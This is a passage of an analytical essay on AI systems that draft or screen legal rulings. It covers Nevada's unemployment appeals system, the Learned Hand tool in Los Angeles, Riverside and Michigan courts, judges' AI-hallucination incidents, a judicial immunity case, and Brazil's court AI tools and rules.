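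Courts may be next to adopt similar tools. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reports that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who led the association when it launched the AI arbitrator, is joining the legal technology company Clio to run its judiciary business.

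## Nevada's AI-written rulings on unemployment appeals

People in Nevada who appeal over unemployment benefits cannot turn down the use of AI, unlike parties offered the AI arbitrator. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) pays for a Google-run system that drafts rulings on their appeals, and an official then checks and signs each one. *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reports that the agency had begun using the system by September 2026.

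Nevada began with appeals, which machines reach last in the slippery-slope argument. The word "appeal" is slightly misleading here, because the agency first decides a claim on what the worker and the employer have submitted, and a hearing takes place only if someone appeals. The official who holds the hearing, known as a referee, therefore does much the same job as a judge of first instance.

### From the hearing to the ruling

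In a hypothetical case, a hotel cook in Reno misses two shifts and loses her job. The hotel says she never called in. She says she texted her supervisor from the hospital where her son was having surgery. The agency accepts the hotel's account, treats the absence as misconduct and denies her benefits.

She has 11 days to appeal. Under Nevada's unemployment statute, the referee must then "inquire into and develop all facts bearing on the issues". Both sides give evidence, now over Zoom. Under the old procedure, the referee then reviewed the record, looked up the law and wrote the decision from scratch. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, Carl Stanfield, the agency's head of IT, said this took 15 minutes for a very simple ruling and up to a day for one with several witnesses and many documents.

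Under the new procedure, the system receives a transcript of the hearing and the documents. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported in 2024 that Nevada would connect an existing model to a database of state unemployment law and earlier appeals, much like the search systems lawyers use for case law, rather than train its own. The model then drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim. A referee signs the draft if they agree with it. Otherwise, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

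| Task | Before | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the witnesses | Referee | Referee |
| Going through the transcript and documents | Referee | System |
| Finding the law | Referee | System, with the referee checking the citations |
| Writing the decision | Referee | System |
| Approving the result | Referee | Referee, with a second state worker involved in the process |

The cook's case depends on whether she sent that text, so the draft has to include a finding on whether she did. The transcript includes the supervisor's answer but not the long pause before it. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, the agency's entry for a 2025 technology award, says that the tool frees referees to concentrate on matters such as witness credibility. But the public descriptions don't mention referees recording whom they believed before they see the draft. Without that step, the referee may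 read a finished argument for the hotel before she has decided whom she believes. It would take the referee a minute or two to note her provisional result at the end of the hearing, and the agency could then count how often the draft differed from it.

### How long the check takes

The agency's estimates of the time involved have changed. Stanfield gave the first set in June 2024, in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, and the second to Route Fifty in May 2025. Agency officials gave the third in March 2026, in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

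| Date | Ruling by hand | System's draft | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3 hours on average | Within 5 minutes | No figure |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

Going from three hours to five minutes would make the work 36 times faster. Checking the draft adds 10 to 30 minutes by the latest estimate, which makes the whole process roughly five to twelve times faster. But when a referee could have written the ruling in ten minutes, checking the draft takes at least as long as writing it by hand. Skip Daly, a state senator and persistent critic of the project, doubted the savings for this reason. How much time the tool saves overall depends on the mix of simple and complex appeals.

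Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people in these hearings, told Gizmodo that the savings appear "only" if the review is "very cursory". This seems too strong. A referee may know by the end of a hearing who should win and still need two hours to write the decision, and a good draft would spare her the typing without changing her judgement. However, people also discover through writing that their reasons don't support their conclusion, and a referee who only edits loses some of that check.

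Unlike the AAA's arbitrator, Nevada's referee has already spent perhaps an hour with the witnesses. Stanfield cited this to defend a check of three to five minutes, telling Route Fifty that the referees "were there" and "know what they're looking for".

This is the agency's best argument, and it works well if the draft arrives the same afternoon, but less well if it arrives two weeks and thirty hearings later. People speak at very roughly 150 words a minute and read at about 250, so the transcript of a one-hour hearing takes about 36 minutes to read. The longest hearings last five hours, and reading their transcripts would take three. Even a 30-minute check therefore relies on the referee's memory for most of what the witnesses said.

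Attending the hearing also doesn't help a referee check the law. Stanfield called the system "somewhat of a training tool" because it can find provisions that a referee has never seen before. But a new referee who learns the law this way would struggle to notice a wrong provision. Lord Sales has the same worry about junior lawyers.

### What 90 per cent accuracy means

The contract with Google required at least 90 per cent of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. The state wanted a somewhat higher rate. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said accuracy mattered because eligible people should get their benefits and because the rulings could end up in court.

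This kind of average can hide a poor record on difficult cases. Suppose 85 of 100 test appeals are easy and the system gets them all right. It can then reach 90% by getting only five of the 15 hard ones right. The measure also depends on the officials' judgement, so a mistake they share with the system counts as a success.

If exactly 90 per cent of drafts were correct, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 80 of them, 20 people would receive a wrong ruling. Experiments on human reviewers could test whether 80 is realistic. Referees working by hand also make mistakes. Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment systems for Colorado and the federal government, told Gizmodo that a state should use such a tool only if it is at least as good as a person. To apply her test, Nevada would need to know how often its referees were wrong before they used the tool, and no such figure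 appears to be public.

### A backlog that shrank before the tool arrived

Nevada wanted the tool because appeals had piled up during the pandemic. Sewell told Gizmodo that more than 40,000 were waiting when he took over in 2023, and that by September 2024 the number was below 5,000. The state had approved the Google contract only a month earlier and the launch was still months away, so the agency must have cleared most of the backlog without it. (In June 2024 The Nevada Independent had reported more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, so either the last stretch went very quickly or the two figures count different things.)

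In May 2025 Stanfield nevertheless spoke as if the tool were in daily use and had helped the agency get "pretty much caught up". The award entry reported "transformational" early results, with decision times down by up to 75 per cent. It also claimed that the agency consistently beat the Department of Justice's timeliness benchmarks, presumably meaning the Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes.

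In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the rollout, delayed by disappointing accuracy, would happen "in the coming weeks". In tests on old appeals, the system had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had failed to gather information from all the documents. Sewell said the agency had fixed both faults, but that teaching the system to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

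Officials in 2025 were most likely describing tests as though they were routine work. The agency may have tried the system on some live cases, but then announcing the rollout ten months later would be odd. The 75 per cent figure is best treated as an estimate from a team applying for a prize.

*Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (American City and County, 2024) reported that a state memo from June 2024 called the technology "well-established" but acknowledged "limited prior deployments". The cost is also hard to establish. The same article put the contract at $1 million, and *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (Edelman, 2024) put it at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026 the project's total price was $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million. These sums may not cover the same things, so they don't prove that the cost doubled.

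The project continued after the emergency that justified it had ended. In 2025 Stanfield argued for it partly on the grounds that the state did not want to be "caught flat footed again" in the next crisis. That aim is reasonable, but it also fits Volokh's point that a system becomes easier to extend after someone has paid for it. Nevada's experience counts against Lord Briggs's prediction that courts must adopt AI or be overwhelmed, since the agency disposed of some 35,000 appeals without it. The comparison is imperfect, because the surge of pandemic claims ended and a surge of chatbot-written claims might not.

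### When the signed ruling is wrong

Suppose the system misses a screenshot of the cook's text message, and the referee signs a ruling that she gave no notice. The cook has 11 days to appeal to the Board of Review, which sits above the referee. She is entitled to a review only if the referee reversed or modified the agency's decision. Here the referee agreed with the agency, so the board may decline to review her case. If she had won, the referee would have reversed the agency, and the hotel would have had a right to appeal.

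The referee's ruling also removes a simpler remedy. The agency can ordinarily reopen its own decision within a year if it finds a mistake, but the statute forbids this after a referee has ruled.

The next appeal is to a court, which considers only questions of law. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that the court cannot replace the referee's judgement on the facts with its own. Under the statute, it is the board's findings of fact that are conclusive, provided evidence supports them and nobody committed fraud. But the board can adopt the referee's findings on the same evidence, so the difference may not help the cook much.

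A July 2024 case that did not involve AI shows how little a court will re-examine. In *Ost v. State of Nevada Department of Employment, Training & Rehabilitation* (FindLaw), the agency told Frederick Ost to repay $9,096 because he had received severance pay while on benefits. Ost missed a telephone hearing and later said he rarely checked his mail. The referee dismissed his appeal, and the board agreed. Ost wanted the courts to review the facts of his claim, but the Nevada Court of Appeals held that the law did not let them. It asked only whether the board had adequate evidence for its findings about the missed hearing.

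The effect of this deference on AI-drafted rulings depends on the kind of error. Citing the wrong statute is an error of law, which a court can correct if the claimant gets that far. Carmona worried that a court might be unable to overturn a ruling based on a hallucinated fact, but if nothing in the record supports the fact, the finding should fail even the lenient test in *Ost*. An omission is harder to correct. If the screenshot is overlooked, the supervisor's testimony that she received no message is still evidence that a reasonable person could accept, so the false finding would probably stand. Of the two faults found in testing, the failure to read every document is therefore more dangerous for claimants.

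Courts commonly defer to whoever found the facts because that person saw the witnesses. That reason holds if the referee formed her own view and used the draft to express it. It largely disappears if the finding came from a system that read the transcript, because a judge could read the same transcript. A court can't tell from the referee's signature which of these happened. The agency must send the court the papers in the case, but it is unclear whether these include the machine's draft, which the court would need in order to see what the referee changed.

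The agency also has to keep the record of a hearing for only six months after the decision, unless someone seeks further review. If it found a fault in the system a year later, it might no longer have the records it needed to recheck the affected rulings. A claimant whose record is gone can ask a district court for a completely new trial, but she needs a good reason for not having appealed in time. She might have one if the system had overlooked a screenshot she submitted, but she may never find out that it did.

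### Notice, consent and the next uses

The system does not require claimants' consent. Dina Neal, a state senator, told The Nevada Independent that the state was contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge". In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece for the same outlet, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll wrote that it was unclear whether the agency would tell claimants about the system, and that they could not opt out. Under the Supreme Court's test for due process in benefit cases, courts weigh what the person stands to lose and the risk of a wrong decision against the government's interest in efficiency. Driscoll thinks Nevada has given efficiency too much weight. Claimants also have an interest in speed, since a correct ruling can come too late to prevent an eviction.

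The agency usually answers that a person reviews everything. That addresses accuracy, but it doesn't tell claimants that a machine drafted their rulings. If the cook knew this about hers, she could check within her 11 days whether it mentioned the screenshot. Letting both sides comment on a summary first, as the AAA does, would catch some omissions with little effort. Vos would require consent for machine-made decisions but not for assistance, and DETR insists that its system only assists.

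Daly fears that reliance on the system will grow. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he said. Sewell has been open about wanting more AI, and in 2024 mentioned call centres and helping people to find jobs, neither of which involves deciding cases. The agency has also shown that it can stop an AI project. It abandoned a plan to use AI for invoices because the plan fell short of the promised benefits.

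Referees may face more subtle pressure. Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck" in a process that the agency designed for speed. The rule that the agency investigates each discrepancy could add to that pressure if referees have to explain themselves, but it could also be the best source of corrections to the system.

In 2024 Stanfield promised that a committee would meet quarterly after the launch to look for hallucinations and bias, but Lyle reported in September 2026 that there had been no review of the system's failures or of automation bias. Edgar Flores, another senator, said lawmakers had heard of people who asked for a human during their appeal and could not reach one. The appeals process is built around a live hearing, so he may have been describing another part of the agency's service.

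Neal wants the 2027 legislature to pass rules on government use of AI, after her broader bill failed in 2025. She expects to demand an audit when agencies say that everything is fine. Auditors could use the discrepancy investigations to count the drafts that referees rejected. To find the errors that referees missed, someone would have to review the hearings behind a sample of signed rulings, preferably within six months.

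## AI clerks in American trial and appeal courts

Nevada's referees work for a state agency, but American judges are now trying similar tools. The best documented is Learned Hand, named after an American judge. Shlomo Klapper, a former litigator and federal law clerk, founded the company in 2024. LawNext's *Learned Hand’s Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use the tool. The tool summarises papers, researches law and drafts rulings for judges. In Michigan, it also helps the Supreme Court decide which appeals to hear.

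### How the tool prepares a ruling

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker in Los Angeles sues her employer for unpaid overtime. The employer files a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The papers run to 300 pages. On page 212, a colleague states that the manager told staff to clock out before cleaning up.

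Court staff can upload the papers, or the tool can take them from the court's case management system. According to Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI*, the tool extracts the relevant facts and follows the procedural requirements for that type of motion. Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that it can then write a research memo or a draft ruling, using samples of the judge's writing to match her style. It generates the text with a combination of language models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

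Learned Hand (2025) calls the system a "closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and the court's own guidance. A process called Deep Verify checks every sentence of a draft order against its sources, and links let the judge do the same. This should catch most invented precedents, but it is much less useful for catching omissions. If the draft leaves out page 212, which shows that the facts are disputed, every remaining sentence can still pass the check, and the facts will seem undisputed to the judge.

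California procedure offers some protection because judges there often publish a tentative ruling before the hearing, so that the lawyers can argue against it. The worker's lawyer could point out that the ruling ignores the colleague's statement. Parties before the AAA's arbitrator do not see the draft award. The protection is weaker for a worker without a lawyer, who may not realise that one missing page has decided the motion.

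### Los Angeles and Riverside

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began its pilot in February 2026 with about half a dozen civil judges, roughly one per cent of a bench that Sud.ua, a Ukrainian legal news site, puts at nearly 600. The contract is worth roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Neighbouring Riverside County is paying $10,000 for a smaller test. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, an investigation republished from the news organisation CalMatters, gives the most detail on both tests.

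| Court | What the tool does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Researches law, summarises motions, helps to draft tentative rulings | Judges must review and edit drafts before adopting them |
| Riverside | Drafts research memos in civil and probate (inheritance) cases | Seven attorneys use the memos to help judges, who decide |
| Michigan Supreme Court | Reviews applications for permission to appeal | Justices decide whether to hear the case |

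Accounts conflict on whether the Los Angeles judges use the tool on live cases. When the court announced the programme in March, Daily Journal's *Learned Hand founder Shlomo Klapper on AI's role in the judge's chamber* reported that selected judges would begin using AI to help prepare and manage cases. The rule about editing drafts before adopting them also implies that a draft can become a real ruling. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, described judges using the tool to help with tentative rulings. But a court spokesperson told CalMatters, in a late May story, that the court tested the tool on motions it had already decided. The court was still "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into service.

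These statements are compatible if the March announcement described the intended use and the judges began by practising on old motions. A judge can, for example, ask the tool for a tentative ruling on a motion she decided last year. Only the spokesperson addressed the question directly, so the Los Angeles judges were most likely testing the tool on decided motions in May 2026, under a contract that also allows its use on pending ones. This conclusion depends on the court's statement being accurate. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs knew that the tool was being tested on their cases. Riverside's attorneys were using it for memos that help judges reach decisions, which sounds more like work on pending cases.

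Litigants could not easily find out for themselves whether a judge had used AI. Both courts' policies require disclosure only of documents written entirely with generative AI. A Los Angeles judge has to edit any draft she adopts, so the requirement presumably wouldn't cover even a lightly edited ruling. Under state rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of AI but don't have to disclose it.

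### From civil motions to prisoners' petitions

The Los Angeles contract includes a roadmap for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. In criminal cases, the roadmap covers motions to suppress, which can keep evidence out of a trial, and motions to reconsider a conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's chief prosecutor, called their inclusion his "greatest concern". He thinks AI could save time on repetitive civil motions but does not trust it to reach conclusions where someone's liberty is at stake.

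The contract also permits use of the tool on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. According to a judge who attended a luncheon in March, two colleagues who lead the criminal branch said the tool could generate a tentative decision on whether to deny a prisoner's petition or let it proceed.

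A petitioner at that stage may not have a lawyer, because the court appoints one only if it finds the case has merit. So the tool could influence a decision before a lawyer had argued the petitioner's side. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a public defender who specialises in these cases, thinks AI could not recognise the racial meanings of words used in them. A current language model may be better at this than she expects, but the court would need to test it on such petitions before relying on it.

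Klapper and Slayton deny that the court plans to use the tool on these petitions. The court's spokesperson confirmed that the contract allows this use but said it "has not commenced in any way". Klapper says such a module would need a bias evaluation and the court's help in building it. Slayton promises quarterly reviews and no expansion until the court's leadership is comfortable, but the court has not published the results that would justify an expansion.

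Riverside's emails suggest why a tool might move to serious cases without first handling larger money claims. Klapper proposed starting with a common civil motion and then expanding "quickly once we earn our stripes". He asked which work caused the most pain and offered the Racial Justice Act as one example. For criminal cases, the court suggested the matters with the largest paper records, naming death penalty petitions and parole revocation. A summarising tool saves the most time on the longest files, so a court that starts with its heaviest paperwork may reach high-stakes cases early, whereas the usual worry about small claims assumes that courts will automate low-stakes cases first.

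Riverside's chief executive says the court doesn't know whether it will expand its use of the tool, and neither court is known to have moved beyond civil and probate work. The evidence so far shows that wider use is permitted and that there is some interest in it. The permission came before the judges had discussed it much. Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, told CalMatters that until recently she had not known the tool could be used beyond civil cases. Judges stay out of contract negotiations for ethical reasons, so the judges who would have to rely on the drafts did not negotiate where the court might use them.

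### Which appeals Michigan hears

Chief Justice John Roberts predicted in 2023 that AI would significantly affect judicial work, "particularly at the trial level" (Browning, 2025, *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*). Yet Michigan's highest court began using Learned Hand in the summer of 2025, about half a year before the Los Angeles pilot.

A party who wants the Michigan Supreme Court to hear a case usually has to apply for permission, or "leave", to appeal. Under the rules in *Part 7.300 · Supreme Court*, the justices can decide the application once the reply brief is filed or its deadline has passed, and they normally do so without oral argument. If they refuse permission, the lower court's decision stands.

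The Michigan Supreme Court often refuses applications in one sentence. In November 2024 it turned down Robert Mitchell, who was in a dispute with GM and the state's unemployment agency, because it was "not persuaded that the questions presented should be reviewed". The order appears in an appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2025). *Kirk Leaphart v. State of Michigan* (2020) follows the same formula. Both orders predate the AI tool, so AI did not cause the lack of reasons. But without reasons, an applicant could not tell whether the tool's summary had missed his best argument.

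The court's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the court uses the software to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. Learned Hand said in a press release that the court's staff have access to the software and that its links let court attorneys verify each claim. These accounts show that the tool helps staff examine applications, but not whether it also recommends granting or refusing them, or how much of its output reaches the justices.

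A prisoner's application might make nine weak arguments and one good one, about a juror who knew the victim. If an AI tool only organises the papers, a staff attorney may still find the good argument. If the tool summarises the application and reduces that argument to half a line, the attorney has to notice that the half-line matters. If it recommends refusal, she also has to disagree with the recommendation. Describing all three tasks as "reviewing" applications hides a large difference in how much the tool influences the result.

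Screening mistakes are also harder to catch when the court wrongly refuses permission, because the case normally ends there and few people will look at it again. If the court wrongly grants permission, the lawyers and justices will probably discover the weakness during full argument. An ethics opinion from the State Bar of Michigan warns that AI makes due process difficult because a litigant cannot question the algorithm. The prisoner in this example might not even know that the court used one.

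A tool that measured applications against existing precedents could also screen out claims that would change the law, as May Donoghue's did.

Human staff also miss good arguments, and presumably miss more as their caseload grows. The court could use the tool only on applications that a staff attorney already thinks should be refused, to check for anything she has overlooked. A false alarm would then take up a few minutes of her time, and the tool could help an application but not hurt it. During its pilot the court compared the tool's output with its own work on past cases, which is a sensible start. It would be useful to know how often the tool's output favored granting the applications that the court had granted.

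### The comparison with human clerks

Courts defend these tools by pointing out that judges have always had help. Rob Oftring, the Los Angeles court's spokesman, says that research attorneys and law clerks have long assisted with summaries, research, analysis and drafting, and that this "does not supplant" the judge's role. This is a good point, because judges regularly sign opinions that a clerk drafted, and few people think those judges have stopped deciding cases.

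Hochman objects that a tentative answer "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken her own position. A Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously, argued similarly that a judge who rejects a draft still uses it as a reference point. Both claims concern anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later judgement, which psychologists have studied in experiments. But Hochman raised the same objection to drafts by human clerks. If he is right, courts have long had this problem, and the comparison with clerks shows only that AI drafts are no worse in this respect.

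AI clerks could be worse than human clerks in other respects. A judge can ask her clerk which argument nearly changed his mind, and he may admit that he went back and forth over the colleague's statement on page 212. A model's answer may not describe how it produced the draft. If courts in ten states use the same tool, it could also repeat one mistake in all of them. When the tool imitates the judge's style, she loses a small cue that the reasoning is not her own.

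Klapper responds to concerns about bias by saying that courts can test a machine, which he calls "the benefit over humans". He is right in principle, since a court could run the same motion a thousand times and change only the plaintiff's name, which it could not do with a human clerk. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published results when CalMatters reported on it in May 2026, so outsiders could not check the claim.

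Changing the names in a test case would not reveal some biases. In *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who uses AI herself, gives an example. A system asked for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case may favour the employer, because large firms that defend employers publish more articles. Every plaintiff would get the same biased framework, whatever her name. Learned Hand's restriction to legal authorities should reduce this risk. Braswell's remedy is to ask for contrary views.

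The Los Angeles court says it tests its tool on motions that judges have already decided. These tests can show how often the tool's draft agrees with the judge's ruling, but not whether a draft influences the judge, who ruled before seeing it. To find out, the court could give several judges the same old motion from another courthouse, with a sound draft for some, a draft containing a planted error for others, and no draft for the rest. If judges given the flawed draft made that error more often than judges given no draft, the draft would have influenced them.

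Defenders of AI clerks say the clerks should be compared with overloaded judges. Klapper recalls cases sitting on his desk for nearly a year because he did not have five spare hours to read the papers. Bridget McCormack, Michigan's former chief justice, writes in Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* that trial judges have to choose between "doing the job well and doing it at all". She has since moved to Clio's courts business, so she has an interest in the answer. She also predicts that nobody will see unemployed judges in their lifetime. She may well be right, but judges could keep their jobs and still decide much less themselves.

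### Errors that reached the docket

Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew an opinion in 2025 after it turned out to contain made-up citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI and that the judges failed to catch the errors. Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges asking for an explanation.

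In their letters of explanation that October, the judges also described changes in their chambers. Neals put his previously unwritten ban on AI into writing. Wingate now has a second clerk check each draft and attaches printed copies of the cases it cites. Attaching the cases should stop invented precedents, since a case that does not exist cannot be printed, but it would do little about a real case that the draft misreads or leaves out.

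These failures complicate the comparison with human clerks, because clerks can use AI too. A judge who trusts a careful clerk may review his draft lightly without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. Braswell forbids her clerks to delegate core functions and judgement to any AI tool, though she depends on them to obey.

Fictitious cases can also enter rulings through lawyers' filings. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, decided in May 2026, a California appeal court found that a trial judge had "cited and relied on a fictitious case" from a lawyer's papers, even though the opposing lawyer had promptly pointed out the errors (Volokh, 2026, *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*). This partly supports using tools like Learned Hand, which offers to flag lawyers' misstatements. An automatic check that every cited case exists would probably have caught this one without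 recommending a ruling.

Most accounts of judges using AI come from such scandals or from judges who volunteer the information, and those who volunteer it risk criticism. In February 2026, a federal appeals panel reviewing a Texas election case remarked on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI to supplement his work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) shows that the panel was not sure he had used it in that case but still quoted Grassley's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Other judges may conclude that it is safer not to disclose their use of AI.

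Braswell opposes compulsory disclosure because it would have a "chilling effect" on judges who are still learning, and prefers that judges explain their use of AI voluntarily. The Texas episode is a problem for that view because, when disclosure is voluntary, only judges who disclose attract criticism. If every judge had to disclose, those who used an AI summary would not be singled out for admitting it.

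### When a litigant sues the judge

T. Matthew Phillips tried another way of challenging a suspected AI ruling. A Nevada state judge, Mari Parlade, denied five of his motions in a divorce case and called them frivolous because they lacked a heading that local rules required. Phillips said the heading was there, just not in capital letters. Yona recounts in *No Can Sue* that Phillips took this as proof that AI had reviewed the motions and that Parlade had not checked the result.

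The evidence was weak, because a simple text search could also mishandle capital letters, as could a clerk who applied the rule too literally. A language model would probably be less likely than a text search to do so.

Phillips sued Parlade in federal court. American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly lack any jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument and dismissed the case for good. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes her reasoning. Courts consider whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the controversy centred on a case before the judge, and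 whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Navarro wrote that issuing a ruling in a pending case is "clearly a normal judicial function".

The test concerns the kind of act, so how the judge reached the ruling made no difference. Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman sees no fact in the decision that supports the allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that Navarro also did not hold that a judge may delegate a ruling to a machine. An appeals court could still overturn such a ruling.

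Judicial immunity exists so that losing parties appeal instead of suing the judge. A judge who feared a lawsuit after every ruling might favour whichever side was more likely to sue. But a damages claim dismissed on this ground ends before the plaintiff can demand documents or question anyone about how the judge reached the decision. If the rules do not require disclosure either, a party who suspects that a machine decided her case has to appeal without knowing how the judge produced the ruling.

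## AI in the overloaded courts of Brazil, China and Pakistan

Lord Briggs expects a flood of claims drafted with AI to push the English courts into using AI themselves. Brazil, China and Pakistan have had overloaded courts for much longer, so if backlogs drive automation, it should have gone furthest there. In all three countries some judges now have AI that finds law and drafts text, but the official position is still that a judge decides.

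The shortage of judges also does not fully explain when courts adopted AI. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) counts fewer than two judges per 100,000 people in Pakistan and eight in Brazil. Yet Brazil's Supreme Court introduced an AI tool in 2019, about five years before Pakistan's trial judges received one. Brazil had digital case files and a national body to coordinate the work, while Pakistan's courts had little technology to build on.

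### Brazil's court-built tools

Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, according to Ferrari and colleagues, or roughly two for every five residents. Only about 12 per cent of cases settle. The average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. That leaves 56 minutes of an eight-hour day for each ruling, including the time the judge spends holding hearings, managing staff and deciding procedural requests.

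Brazil's courts began moving to electronic files in 2006, and by 2021 parties filed 97.2 per cent of new cases electronically. A national database called CODEX now holds the records of more than 337 million proceedings. As with Volokh's street cameras, much of the expensive infrastructure was already in place when language models became available.

| Tool | Court | What the machine does | What a person still does |
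|---|---|---|---|
| VICTOR | Supreme Court | Flags appeals that may raise one of 28 known constitutional themes | A civil servant makes the final classification |
| Athos | Superior Court of Justice | Groups appeals that raise the same legal question | Judges decide the question |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Helps to assess cases and draft rulings | Judges decide the case |
| MARIA | Supreme Court | Drafts summaries and headnotes for opinions | Justices edit and validate them |
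| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro State Court | Drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings | The judge asks for a draft and decides whether to adopt it |
| ChatJT | Labour courts | Helps to write rulings that fit existing precedent | The judge decides the case |

VICTOR and Athos came first in Brazil, and both sort cases for the country's highest courts. So Brazil, like Michigan, did not start with small claims and work upwards.

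Athos can affect the outcome of a case without drafting any part of the ruling. Suppose 5,000 bank customers appeal over the same fee, and one of them says she never signed the contract. Athos groups the appeals by how similar their text is, the court decides the shared question once, and lower courts follow that precedent. If nobody removes her appeal from the group, she may lose under a ruling about people who did sign.

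By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts without going up to the Superior Court of Justice. Ferrari and colleagues attribute this partly to Athos. That seems fair, but a binding precedent discourages appeals no matter how the court identified the cases it covers, so staff who grouped those cases by hand would have achieved part of the same reduction. The figure also doesn't cover the tools that draft rulings.

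### What Resolution 615 allows

While the courts were building these systems, many judges were already using ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots through personal subscriptions. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees every Brazilian court except the Supreme Court, responded with new rules. CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced a resolution from 2020 that predated this technology. Its main rules for generative AI are these:

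- Judges should preferably use tools that their court provides and monitors. They may take out a private subscription if the court offers no system tailored to judicial work.
- Judges remain fully responsible for their decisions, whether the tool is private or the court's own.
- Judges with private subscriptions must take training. Courts that buy a tool must train staff before they use it.
- When AI helps to write a ruling, the court's internal system must log this automatically. The judge chooses whether to mention it in the ruling.

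Itabira Online reports that Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the council member who supervised the drafting of the rules, promised that "no one will be judged by a robot". Whether that promise holds depends on how well the rules separate writing a draft decision from deciding the case.

They do this by sorting tools into low and high risk, much as European rules single out high-risk systems. Producing text for a ruling is low risk if the judge supervises it and the text follows her instructions. Summaries are also low risk if a person supervises them, although an omission in one can decide a case. Deciding how the law applies to particular facts is high risk, and so is valuing someone's damages, which Vos cites as a largely mechanical task. A court may build a high-risk tool, but it has to assess the tool's impact on people's rights and audit it regularly. Judges may not use commercial chatbots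 for high-risk work.

This line is sensible but hard to enforce. If the menu case came before a judge in Rio, she could tell the tool, "The owner complained by phone on the third day, so dismiss the claim." She would have made the decision and left only the drafting to the tool. If she wrote only "Draft the judgment", the tool would have to determine whether the phone call counted as a complaint. Both requests could produce the same text. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the judge's prompt as well as a log entry showing that she used AI. But for privacy reasons, the resolution requires that AI systems bought by courts allow prompts to be deleted or never stored.

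Ferrari served on the group that prepared the resolution, and in her article she interprets it as forbidding judges to ask generative AI what they should decide. The text is somewhat looser, banning AI as an autonomous decision-maker only "without due guidance, interpretation, verification and review" by the judge. A judge who asked a court-built tool for an answer and then checked it carefully could argue that she had complied. But judges have 56 minutes for each ruling, so they may not check carefully enough.

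Private subscriptions are even harder to monitor. The court's log doesn't record a judge's use of a chatbot on her own account, so the court relies on her to report it. Judges are most likely to need private tools in courts that haven't built their own, so oversight is weakest in the courts with the least technology.

The optional disclosure rule leaves the parties in much the same position as litigants in Los Angeles. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can see audit reports, but the resolution gives a losing party no express right to the log for her own case. The CNJ could give her access with little extra work, since the court must already keep the log.

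The new rules may also have widened the range of permitted uses. Ferrari and colleagues say the 2020 resolution prohibited AI in criminal sentencing. The 2025 resolution still bans software that predicts crime from a person's character or behaviour. But it lists tools that help to interpret facts as crimes among the high-risk uses, which courts may develop under supervision, though this doesn't show that any court has built such a tool.

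### China's similar-case system

Ferrari and colleagues quote a description of China as "probably the most advanced and prolific judicial user of AI". Heavy caseloads are part of the reason, but the government also wants China to lead in AI and wants to strengthen the courts' legitimacy and reach. Its "smart court" programme serves both aims, so China might well have automated a good deal even with lighter caseloads.

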